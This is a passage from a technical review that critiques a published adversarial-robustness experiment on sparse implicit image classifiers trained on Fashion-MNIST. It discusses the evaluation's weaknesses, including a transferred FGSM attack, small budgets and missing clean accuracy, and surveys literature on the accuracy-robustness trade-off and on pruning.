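The other three l1 models, on 400, 900 and 1,000 images, all have a ratio of 0.1 and far fewer weights than expected from the curve. A ratio of 1 penalises the weights ten times as heavily and should normally give a sparser model, yet the two models with that ratio are on the curve. The published settings cannot explain this. Tsai and colleagues may have changed something they do not report, such as the rescaling of the baseline or the cut-off below which a weight counts as zero, or the table may contain a misprint. The l1 penalty's two widest leads, at around 76% and 50% sparsity, both depend on these models.

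The results show no sign that robustness grows with the strength of the l1 penalty. If the penalty causes the robustness, as claimed, a heavier one should help, at least until it starts to reduce accuracy. The most robust of the twelve models had the lightest l1 penalty, with a ratio of 0.01. The two l1 models with a ratio of 1 reached 78.3% and 77.6% at one grey level, and the three with a ratio of 0.1 ranged from 72.3% to 79.3%. The number of images also varied, so these results do not prove that the penalty is useless.

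The 500-image pair has the same problem. The previous section showed that the perspective penalty is probably just an l1 penalty, with a ratio of 0.2 or 2 depending on how the code applied α. The l1 model on 500 images had a ratio of 1. The comparison may therefore be between two l1 penalties of different weights, with the perspective model's either lighter or heavier.

### Separating the attack from ordinary errors

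A model can misclassify an attacked image because of the attack, or because it would have misclassified the original too. Each model's clean accuracy would separate these cases, but the robustness tables do not include it.

Comparing the two budgets partly avoids this problem. The fall in accuracy from one grey level to two measures the added effect of a stronger attack, and errors on clean images largely cancel out. At 500 images, the l1 model lost 3.3 points and the perspective model 3.5. The six l1 models lost between 3.0 and 5.0 points, averaging 3.6. Five of the six perspective models lost between 2.5 and 3.8 points, averaging 3.3, while the sixth, at 100 images, lost 7.7.

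Apart from that one model, the extra grey level lowered accuracy by about the same amount under both penalties. The l1 models seem to have started from a higher clean accuracy. If the first grey level lowers accuracy as much as the second, the clean accuracies at 500 images would be 81.6% for the l1 model and 80.8% for the perspective model, which accounts for 0.8 points of the l1 model's 1.0-point lead. For the pair at about 76% sparsity, the same calculation gives 76.2% and 64.9%, which accounts for 11.3 points of the 15.1-point lead.

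This is only a rough estimate, because the first grey level may reduce accuracy by more or less than the second. Tsai and colleagues probably had the twelve numbers that would settle the matter, but they did not publish them. On the published figures, "more accurate" describes the l1 models at least as well as "more robust" does.

### Random variation

On Fashion-MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, a measured accuracy of 78% has a standard error of about 0.41 points (the square root of 0.78 × 0.22 / 10,000). If the two 500-image models had been tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.59 points, so a lead of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance.

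Both models were presumably tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the test set, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. The lead would then be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test images.

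The choice of training images is a larger source of error. Tsai and colleagues report a single fit for each setting and do not say how they drew the samples. Two of their l1 models have the same coefficients but were trained on 900 and 1,000 images. The model trained on 1,000 images was 4.4 points more accurate at one grey level and 6.3 points more accurate at two, and its sparsity was 47%, compared with 65% for the other model. Going from 400 to 900 images with the same coefficients had raised accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.5 points. The last hundred images seem unlikely to matter so much more than the previous five hundred, so either fits vary a lot from one sample to the next or some other setting probably changed.

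If repeated fits vary by several points, most of the differences between the penalties could be noise. Refitting each model on ten different samples would show how much the fits vary, and would need no new method.

### Which network the attack targeted

FGSM needs the gradient of a particular network's loss. The formula that Tsai and colleagues print is:

u′ = u + ε · sign(∇N(u))

N is the baseline network, not the refitted model. The formula is incomplete as written, because the baseline has ten output scores, each with its own gradient, and the formula includes neither the loss nor the true label. The paper cites the original FGSM paper, so the formula was presumably meant to use the gradient of the baseline's loss. If the code followed the formula, it computed the altered images from the baseline and used the same images to test every refitted model.

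The baseline would then have faced a direct attack, while the refitted models faced a transferred one, designed for a different network. A transferred attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Suppose the baseline score is 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and the refitted score is 3u₁ − 2u₂. The two agree on every image in which both pixels have the same value. An attacker who targets the baseline darkens both pixels by ε. This lowers both scores by ε, since 3ε − 2ε = ε, so the two models look equally robust. An attacker who targets the refitted model would darken the first pixel and brighten the second, each by ε, and its score would fall by 5ε.

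More generally, suppose an attacker lowers a score with weights w and the test applies the same change to a score with weights w′. The second score falls by ε times the sum of w′ⱼ · sign(wⱼ). This sum equals the l1 norm of w′ only if every non-zero weight in w′ has the same sign as the corresponding weight in w. Reducing the l1 norm protects against the worst change, but a transferred attack generally does not apply that change. The test therefore did not directly measure what the l1 penalty is meant to control.

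Researchers knew about this problem well before 2022. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that when adversarial examples are transferred from an original model to its defended version, the defended model can appear robust merely because its weaknesses differ from the original's. The paper also reports that PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean an image before classifying it, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation but less than 10% under stronger attacks.

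Athalye and Carlini (2018) write more bluntly in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that security against oblivious attacks, which take no account of the defence, is "far from sufficient to be interesting or useful in practice". Carlini had helped define this extremely weak kind of attacker solely to show that some defences fail even against it.

A transferred attack works better the more the two networks resemble each other. SIM models imitate the baseline's hidden values, so they may be more vulnerable to the baseline's adversarial examples than an unrelated network would be. This makes the test somewhat stronger than a typical transferred attack, but it also means that a model could score better just by imitating the baseline less closely. Matching was looser in some l1 models than in others, and Tsai and colleagues do not report how closely any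 model matched.

The formula may also be loose notation, and the code may have used each model's own gradient. If so, the comparison with the baseline would be fair, and the remaining objections would be about the strength of the attack.

### Small budgets and half the pixels

Changing only half of the pixels weakens the attack further. For a single weighted sum of the pixels, changing a random half has half the effect on average, so a budget of 2/255 on half of the pixels is about as strong as 1/255 on all of them. The reduction would be smaller if the attacker chose the half with the largest gradients. Tsai and colleagues do not say how they chose the pixels or why they changed only half.

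The budgets were already small for this data set. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimates limits on how robust any classifier can be, uses budgets of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), 0.2 and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) reports that FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 91.22% to 47.51% at 0.1 and to 37.98% at 0.2. On MNIST, the same attack at 0.1 lowered accuracy only from 99.01% to 90.99%, so classifiers seem much easier to fool on clothing than on digits.

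Still, a small budget was reasonable for this comparison. None of the twelve models was trained against attacks, and most lost three or four points of accuracy per grey level. At 25 grey levels, they might all have fallen close to zero, leaving nothing to compare. However, the results apply only to small changes, and they do not show that either penalty would help against the budgets other researchers use.

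### Stronger attacks and the 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists common mistakes in robustness tests. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), evidently added after the list came out, goes through the items one by one. The list recommends reporting clean accuracy, trying diverse attacks, checking that iterative attacks have converged, and not using FGSM. It also calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed to target the particular defence.

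The 2022 SIM experiment specifies its budgets but misses most of these points. The checklist is not meant to be applied mechanically, and its items are presented as neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. But the items missing here are the ones that would distinguish a robust model from one that happens to resist a single weak attack.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which became the usual stronger test. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which steers the image towards chosen wrong labels. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves the image into a different class. Square tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients and keeps those that work.

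One result in that paper shows how much the choice of attack matters. The original evaluation of a defended network on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, gave a robust accuracy of 33.38% at 4/255. The four attacks gave 31.0%, 27.7%, 28.4% and 46.8% separately, and 27.6% together. The 46.8% came from Square, so using only that attack would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by 19 points. Most of the gaps between the two penalties in the SIM experiment are much smaller than that.

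AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images at several budgets. Running the same test on all twelve SIM models would be a small experiment.

### Attacking a model defined by an equation

Implicit models need extra care because attacks on them can fail for technical reasons. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) studied implicit models that use a general-purpose solver to find their hidden state. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples and limited its solver to eight steps per image. The table shows its accuracy under different tests.

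| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.24% |
| Ten-step PGD with the standard gradient formula | 79.97% |
| Ten-step PGD with a gradient computed through explicit solver steps | 37.07% |
| Square attack, without gradients | 5.95% |

An attack that raises accuracy is a clear warning sign. The standard formula for the gradient assumes the solver has found a state that satisfies the equation. After eight steps, the solver's relative error was still above 75%, so the attack followed a wrong gradient. Running PGD for 1,000 steps did not help and left accuracy at 80.10%.

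Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a model whose solver had 50 steps. They read the answer from an early step, before the attack's effect had built up. This version reached 75.25% accuracy under an ordinary attack on the final state, but only 12.44% when they attacked the intermediate states.

A model trained without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 92.53%, but ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy to zero without any special adjustment, so being defined by an equation does not by itself make a network robust. Adversarially trained implicit models did about as well against the strongest attacks as ordinary layered networks of the same size. For the smaller pair, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.37% for the implicit model and 48.51% for the layered one.

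SIM models are easier to analyse because their state equation has exactly one solution, but reaching it can take hundreds of steps. Tsai and colleagues do not report how many steps they used in testing or how close the models came to the solution. If they stopped too early, even the predictions on unaltered images could be wrong.

A direct attack on a SIM model would nevertheless be simple. The following formula is derived here from the state equation and does not appear in the SIM paper. For a given image, let P be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. If the pixels change by a small amount du and no unit switches on or off, the change in the state satisfies

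dx = P(A dx + B du)

Solving for dx and inserting it in the output equation gives the matrix that turns small pixel changes into changes in the ten scores:

J = C(I − PA)⁻¹PB + D

The inverse exists because the absolute row sums of PA are at most 0.99. J resembles the sensitivity matrix S, but it keeps the signs of the weights and includes only the units that are active on the image. No entry of J is larger in absolute value than the corresponding entry of S.

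Computing each gradient for an attack requires solving one linear system with 112 unknowns. A 40-step PGD attack on 10,000 images would solve 400,000 of these systems per model, which is little work for a modern computer. It would also have to find the new state at every step. This attack would use the right network and gradient, and it would avoid the difficulties that Yang and colleagues describe as long as the state equation is solved accurately.

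### Testing standards in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have turned from testing defences to testing attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same compute limit and scoring it by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. One of the PGD versions in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss can cause gaps like this, so a robustness figure may depend on which library the researcher used.

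Tsai and colleagues do not name a library for their attack. FGSM takes only a few lines of code, so this kind of error is less likely than with a more complicated attack. The uncertainty about which gradient they used matters more.

Cinà and colleagues also prefer a curve of accuracy against budget to a result at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, base their whole method on such curves. For each image, they use attacks to search for the smallest change that fools the model. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε, so one set of attacks gives the entire curve.

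They found that rankings at a single budget are unstable. When they varied the budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under l2 attacks. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under per-pixel attacks. A defence may also score well at one budget because the attack was weak, and AutoAttack's result doesn't show how far it is from the worst case. Their combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they held back for testing.

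Each SIM model was tested at only two budgets, but one pair of models changed order between them. The l1 model on 900 images was 1.2 points ahead of the perspective model on 200 images at a budget of one grey level, and 0.2 points behind at a budget of two. The order of the twelve models is otherwise almost the same at both budgets. A full curve would start at a budget of zero, which would give the clean accuracy that the tables leave out.

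### What speaks for the experiment

Robustness was only one of two demonstrations of SIM, and Tsai and colleagues did not claim to compete with the best defences of the time. They also published the coefficients and sample sizes of all twelve models, whereas many papers print only the plot. Nobody could have noticed the problems with the comparison without those numbers.

The transferred attack is also less of a problem for the comparison between the penalties than for the comparison with the baseline, because both sets of refitted models imitate the same baseline and faced the same attack. Any unfair advantage the l1 models had must have come from imitating the baseline less closely or from the larger samples.

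FGSM may work better in this setting than its reputation suggests. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and a single step in the right direction comes close to the worst change. Few units should switch when the pixels move by one or two grey levels, unless strong loops amplify the change. FGSM is most misleading for networks trained on FGSM examples, and the SIM models were not trained that way. A direct PGD attack at these budgets might therefore lower the accuracies only slightly more than a direct FGSM attack would. It is much harder to guess how the effect of a direct attack would compare with that of a transferred one, because that depends on how the signs of the new weights differ from the baseline's.

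## Where the loss of accuracy comes from

A refitted network can lose clean accuracy because the penalty shrinks its useful weights too far, because too few weights remain, or because the most predictive features are also the easiest for an attacker to disturb. SIM's published robustness tables omit clean accuracy, so they don't show which of these causes is responsible.

### Telling the causes apart

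Shrinkage is the easiest cause to test for. The test is to refit, without the penalty, only the weights that the penalty left non-zero. If clean accuracy recovers, shrinkage caused the loss. In the one-weight example of the first section, the l1 penalty reduced the weight from 1 to 0.75, and refitting would bring it back to 1. For SIM, the refit is a least-squares problem with a limit on row sums, so it is still convex.

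If the network has too few weights, refitting them will not help much, and the network will do badly even on its training images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST with a strong version of TRADES, a robust training method explained below. The smaller network had a clean accuracy of 97.54%, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training, and it reached only 97.50% on its training images. The larger network had a clean accuracy of 99.59%, slightly above the 99.51% from ordinary training, so the smaller one probably had too few weights.

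Both remedies together would not remove a conflict between features. With such a conflict, any gain in clean accuracy beyond some point would lower robust accuracy, no matter how many weights the network has.

SIM could also lose accuracy by overfitting, because it fits few images, as few as 100 in one case. An overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

| Cause | Accuracy on training images | Remedy | Likely effect of the remedy on robust accuracy |
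|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Low | Refit the surviving weights without a penalty | Rises or changes little |
| Lost capacity | Low | Allow more weights | Rises |
| Too few images | High | Add images | Rises |
| Conflict between features | Below the best possible | Use the fragile features again | Falls |

An experiment on SIM could test all four. One would train models with each penalty at several strengths on the same images, and repeat the training for several samples and sample sizes. One would measure each model's accuracy on training images, clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under a PGD attack aimed at that model, then refit the surviving weights without the penalty and measure again. Starting from a larger baseline would test for lost capacity. Tsai and colleagues did not run this experiment, which is proposed here.

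### One reliable feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label. The version here has 900 of them, each equal to 0.1y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

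A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the average of all 900 predicts y well. Averaging divides the noise by 30, so the average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.033. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so clean accuracy is 99.9%.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2 can shift each weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This turns the average from 0.1y into −0.1y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The reliable feature only moves from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign never changes. A classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

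Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ at this budget. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because the reliable feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. After the attack, the weak features of an example from class 1 look exactly like those of class −1. If the reliable feature is still 1, no classifier can tell the attacked example from an unaltered example of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Each point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

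More data would not remove the limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training examples are scarce, especially on MNIST. In that case it works like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. With larger training sets, the benefit disappeared and clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary training.

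### Which features each penalty selects

The penalties in the SIM paper would favor different classifiers of these two. The following calculation, like the others in this subsection, is this reference's own. A fair comparison requires scaling both classifiers to a typical score of 1. The reliable feature then has a weight of 1, and each of the 900 weak features has a weight of 1/90, since 900 × 0.1/90 = 1.

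| Penalty | Reliable feature | 900 weak features | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 10 | Reliable |
| Ridge | 1 | 1/9 | Weak |
| Perspective, with a price on the switches | 2 | 20 | Reliable |
| Perspective, with free switches | 1 | 1/9 | Weak |

The l1 norm also determines how far an attack can move the score, by the duality explained earlier. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can move the weak features' score by 0.2 × 10 = 2, from 1 to −1, but the reliable feature's score by only 0.2.

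Combining the two lowers the ridge penalty further. Among all classifiers with a typical score of 1, the one with the smallest penalty, 0.1, has a weight of 0.1 on the reliable feature and 0.01 on each weak one. Its clean accuracy is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is 0.3%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a related result for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep a wide margin between the classes. If its weights have an l2 norm of 1, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. The theorem requires the d weak features to have a mean of at least 4/√d. For 900 features the minimum is 0.133, so the mean of 0.1 in the example is slightly too low for the theorem to apply.

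In practice, training balances a penalty against the fitting error. Suppose we predict y by linear regression with unlimited data. Without a penalty, the best weights are 0.33 for the reliable feature and 0.007 for each weak one, which gives 99.6% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy. The Lasso drops all 900 weak features once its coefficient λ reaches 0.042 and keeps the reliable feature until λ reaches 1.8. Between these values, clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

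The weight on the reliable feature shrinks from 0.88 to zero across that range, but its sign stays the same, so the predicted class does too. Shrinkage therefore doesn't reduce accuracy here, and the entire loss comes from the conflict between features. A very heavy ridge penalty has the opposite effect to the Lasso's. It makes the weights proportional to each feature's correlation with the label, and robust accuracy drops from 3.9% to 0.3%.

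The l1 penalty favours features with a large effect per unit of weight, however often they are wrong. If the strong feature equalled the label only 60% of the time, the Lasso would still use it alone for λ between 0.20 and 0.40. Clean and robust accuracy would both be 60%, so gaining this robustness would lower clean accuracy by about 40 points.

SIM has less freedom to make this choice because it has to match the baseline's scores. Suppose the baseline uses the average of the weak features, scaled as in the table. Replacing it with the reliable feature lowers the l1 norm by 9 but adds an average squared error of 0.31 per image. If the l1 and matching coefficients are equal, as in two of the six l1 models, the switch lowers SIM's objective only with fewer than 29 images. Dividing the scores by 16, as in the earlier example, would raise this limit to about 460. Those two models used 500 and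 2,000 images, more than either limit. The other four had relatively lighter penalties, so their limits are lower. SIM's models may therefore keep most of the baseline's fragile features, whichever penalty they use.

Selecting features can also improve robustness on real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Training only on well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier without adversarial examples. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

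### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. El Ghaoui, a co-author of the SIM paper, was also one of the authors of this one. The natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to carry them across. The two sum to the robust error:

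robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the example above, a classifier that averages the weak features has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

Zhang and colleagues also give an extreme example. Points are spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is useless in practice, but it has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

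Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two errors separately. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the network gives a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted class. TRADES minimises the average of:

φ(f(x)y) + max over permitted x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/c)

Here φ is a smooth stand-in for counting errors, such as the logistic loss, and is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is small when the classifier is correct on the original image. The second is small when the classifier gives the same answer on the original and attacked images, and it does not use the label. The number c sets the balance between the two terms. In the strip example, a very large c leads to the classifier that labels every strip correctly, and a c close to zero leads to the one that labels everything "positive".

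Zhang and colleagues proved that an expression of this form is an upper bound on the robust error, and that no uniformly better bound exists for the usual choices of φ. They reported about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the defences in an earlier review reached at most about 47%. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

The decomposition does not determine whether the two errors must conflict. Lowering the boundary error may raise the natural error, as in both examples, or leave it unchanged if the classes are far apart.

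### Distances between image classes

Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in common image data sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. For each training image, they measured the per-pixel (l-infinity) distance to the nearest training image of another class. The table compares the smallest such distance in each data set with a typical perturbation budget. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

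| Data set | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The smallest distances between test images and training images of another class were slightly larger.

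If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right, even when the input is changed by up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change of at most r alters each distance by at most r, so the image stays within r of its own class and at least r from the others. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27 grey levels, while attacks are usually limited to 8.

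Tsipras and colleagues' task fails this condition because random noise makes its classes overlap. Their theorem also assumes a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the two classes' average weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image data comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

However, the proof assumes that one can measure the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a few of them. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, note that a classifier based on the nearest training images reaches only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the data sets, but only to prove that such networks exist, not to propose a way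 to train them. They did not measure how far apart the classes are in Fashion-MNIST, where coats and shirts may be closer together than different handwritten digits are.

Their training results suggest that the main problem is generalisation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD examples correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. The network had enough capacity to fit both kinds of training image, but its robustness generalised poorly to new images.

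Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve generalisation. On SVHN, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because dropout improved both, an intrinsic conflict between them cannot explain the clean accuracy it recovered. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

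### When the right answer changes during the attack

Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness may be flawed, because it requires a classifier to keep its answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the correct answer changes.

In the 900-feature task, an attack can change which class is more likely. Suppose an attacked example has a reliable feature of 1 and weak features that average −0.1. The reliable feature alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for class 1, but the weak features give odds of about 66 million to 1 for class −1 (this reference's calculation). An ideal observer would therefore answer −1, which the usual definition counts as an error. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to a two-feature version of the task on similar grounds, because the attack in that version produces no proper adversarial examples under the paper's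 definition.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, base a new measure of error on this objection. The usual robust error compares the network's output at the attacked image with the true label probabilities at the original image. Their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) compares the output with the true probabilities at the attacked image itself. A network that always gives the true probabilities then has zero error, so the same network can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the strip example of Zhang and colleagues, the classifier that labels every strip correctly has the worst possible robust error but would have a SCORE of zero.

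True label probabilities are unknown for real images, so nobody can compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues prove that, for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality:

|M − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ M + C

M is the usual robust error, and C is the average largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing M at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once M falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the network has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional demonstration with C of about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and began to rise when M reached C.

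The argument matters only where C is large. If image classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, a permitted change rarely turns one class into another, so C should be small unless many images are already ambiguous. Changing an image of a coat by one or two grey levels hardly ever makes it an image of a shirt, so the definition probably explains little of any accuracy loss in the SIM experiment.

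### Attacks on sparse networks

If ordinary training relies on many weak features, removing weights might make a network more robust. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, mention two studies of pruned networks from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about this.

Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights, retrained, and attacked each network directly. For linear classifiers, sparsity improved accuracy under FGSM, but the l2 change needed to fool them stayed the same or shrank slightly. This agrees with the earlier duality argument, in which the l1 norm controls only per-pixel attacks. For deep networks, both accuracy under FGSM and the l2 change needed to fool them increased with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell.

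They also tested existing, very sparse networks. The table gives accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, and the average l2 change that the DeepFool attack needed to alter the answer. Both networks classify MNIST digits. The first has only fully connected layers, and the second also has convolutions.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | l2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
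| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The first network became more robust to one attack and less robust to the other. An FGSM test alone, like the one in the SIM paper, would have missed the loss of robustness. Guo and colleagues warn that robustness can fall before clean accuracy does, so someone who prunes until clean accuracy drops may already have made the network less robust.

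They also tried an l1 penalty on the values of the hidden units instead of the weights. In LeNet-300-100, a moderate penalty raised the share of inactive units from 45% to 76% and accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%. A heavier penalty made 95% of the units inactive and lowered accuracy under FGSM to 21.0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.96% and 98.27% throughout, so neither shrinkage nor lost capacity visibly reduced it, even though robustness changed by more than ten points.

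### Pruning networks trained against attacks

The benefit largely disappears when the network has already had adversarial training. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) surveys 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness and re-tests those with usable code under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows two methods, HYDRA and HARP, on an 18-layer network. Both learn which weights matter most for accuracy on attacked images and remove the rest, and HARP also chooses how sparse each layer should be. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

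| Data and method | Before pruning | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.4% / 45.7% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 76.2% / 42.5% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| SVHN, HARP | 90.7% / 42.1% | 93.0% / 45.4% | 92.8% / 46.0% | 93.4% / 34.4% |
| SVHN, HYDRA | 90.5% / 44.7% | 91.0% / 44.1% | 89.9% / 45.3% | 85.7% / 34.2% |

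On CIFAR-10, HYDRA lost both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that the network lost capacity. HARP gained two points of clean accuracy and lost four points of robust accuracy, so it traded robustness for clean accuracy, the opposite of what the l1 penalty did in the two-feature example. The benchmark includes pre-pruning results for five methods on two networks. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell in nine of these ten cases and rose by one point in the other. At 99%, it fell in all ten.

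The case for sparsity is stronger on SVHN. HARP improved both standard and robust accuracy at 90% and 95% sparsity, though robust accuracy dropped sharply at 99%. But several methods were not written for SVHN, and some of the models were difficult to train, so the benchmark's conclusions are based mainly on CIFAR-10.

The choice of which weights to remove also affects robust accuracy. Removing the smallest 90% of weights in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network left 39.7% robust accuracy, while a simple rule that allows each layer a different sparsity left 42.2%. With 99% of weights removed, the figures were 30.0% and 37.0%.

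An adversarially trained network needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary network, and this is harder to maintain with few weights. Adversarial training also discourages the use of fragile features before pruning begins. These differences may explain why sparsity helps ordinary networks more, though the benchmark does not test this.

These results do not establish what an l1 penalty on the weights does. One surveyed method, RSR, adds such a penalty during adversarial training and then removes the smallest weights. Its original tests included FGSM and PGD with few steps, and the benchmark did not re-test it with AutoAttack.

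More recent work still reports that pruning can improve the robustness of networks whose training did not focus on attacks. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes weights that respond strongly to differences in style, such as those between photographs and drawings. On the image collections PACS and OfficeHome, a network with 80% of its weights removed beat the full network under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength. The paper's hypothesis is that attacks exploit the same weights that are sensitive to style. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, also cites evidence that pruning can improve robustness in supervised learning.

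For ordinary networks, the gains continue up to 80% sparsity and sometimes beyond, but become losses at around 99% in small digit classifiers. For adversarially trained networks, 90% sparsity is usually too much on CIFAR-10, while on SVHN the limit is about 95%. SIM's robustness models were between 6% and 77% sparse, below most of these limits. But they started from a small network, and most were fitted to fewer than 1,000 images, so these limits may not apply to them.

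### The remaining cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) describes the drop as often substantial but gives no single figure for the leading models. The size of the drop therefore has to be estimated from older measurements, which may overstate today's gap.

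In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust methods had clean accuracy eight to ten points lower than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, at between 83.5% and 85.6% compared with 93.8%. The same methods raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 from zero to between 40% and 49%. In 2023, Bai and colleagues reported 85.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other model then listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

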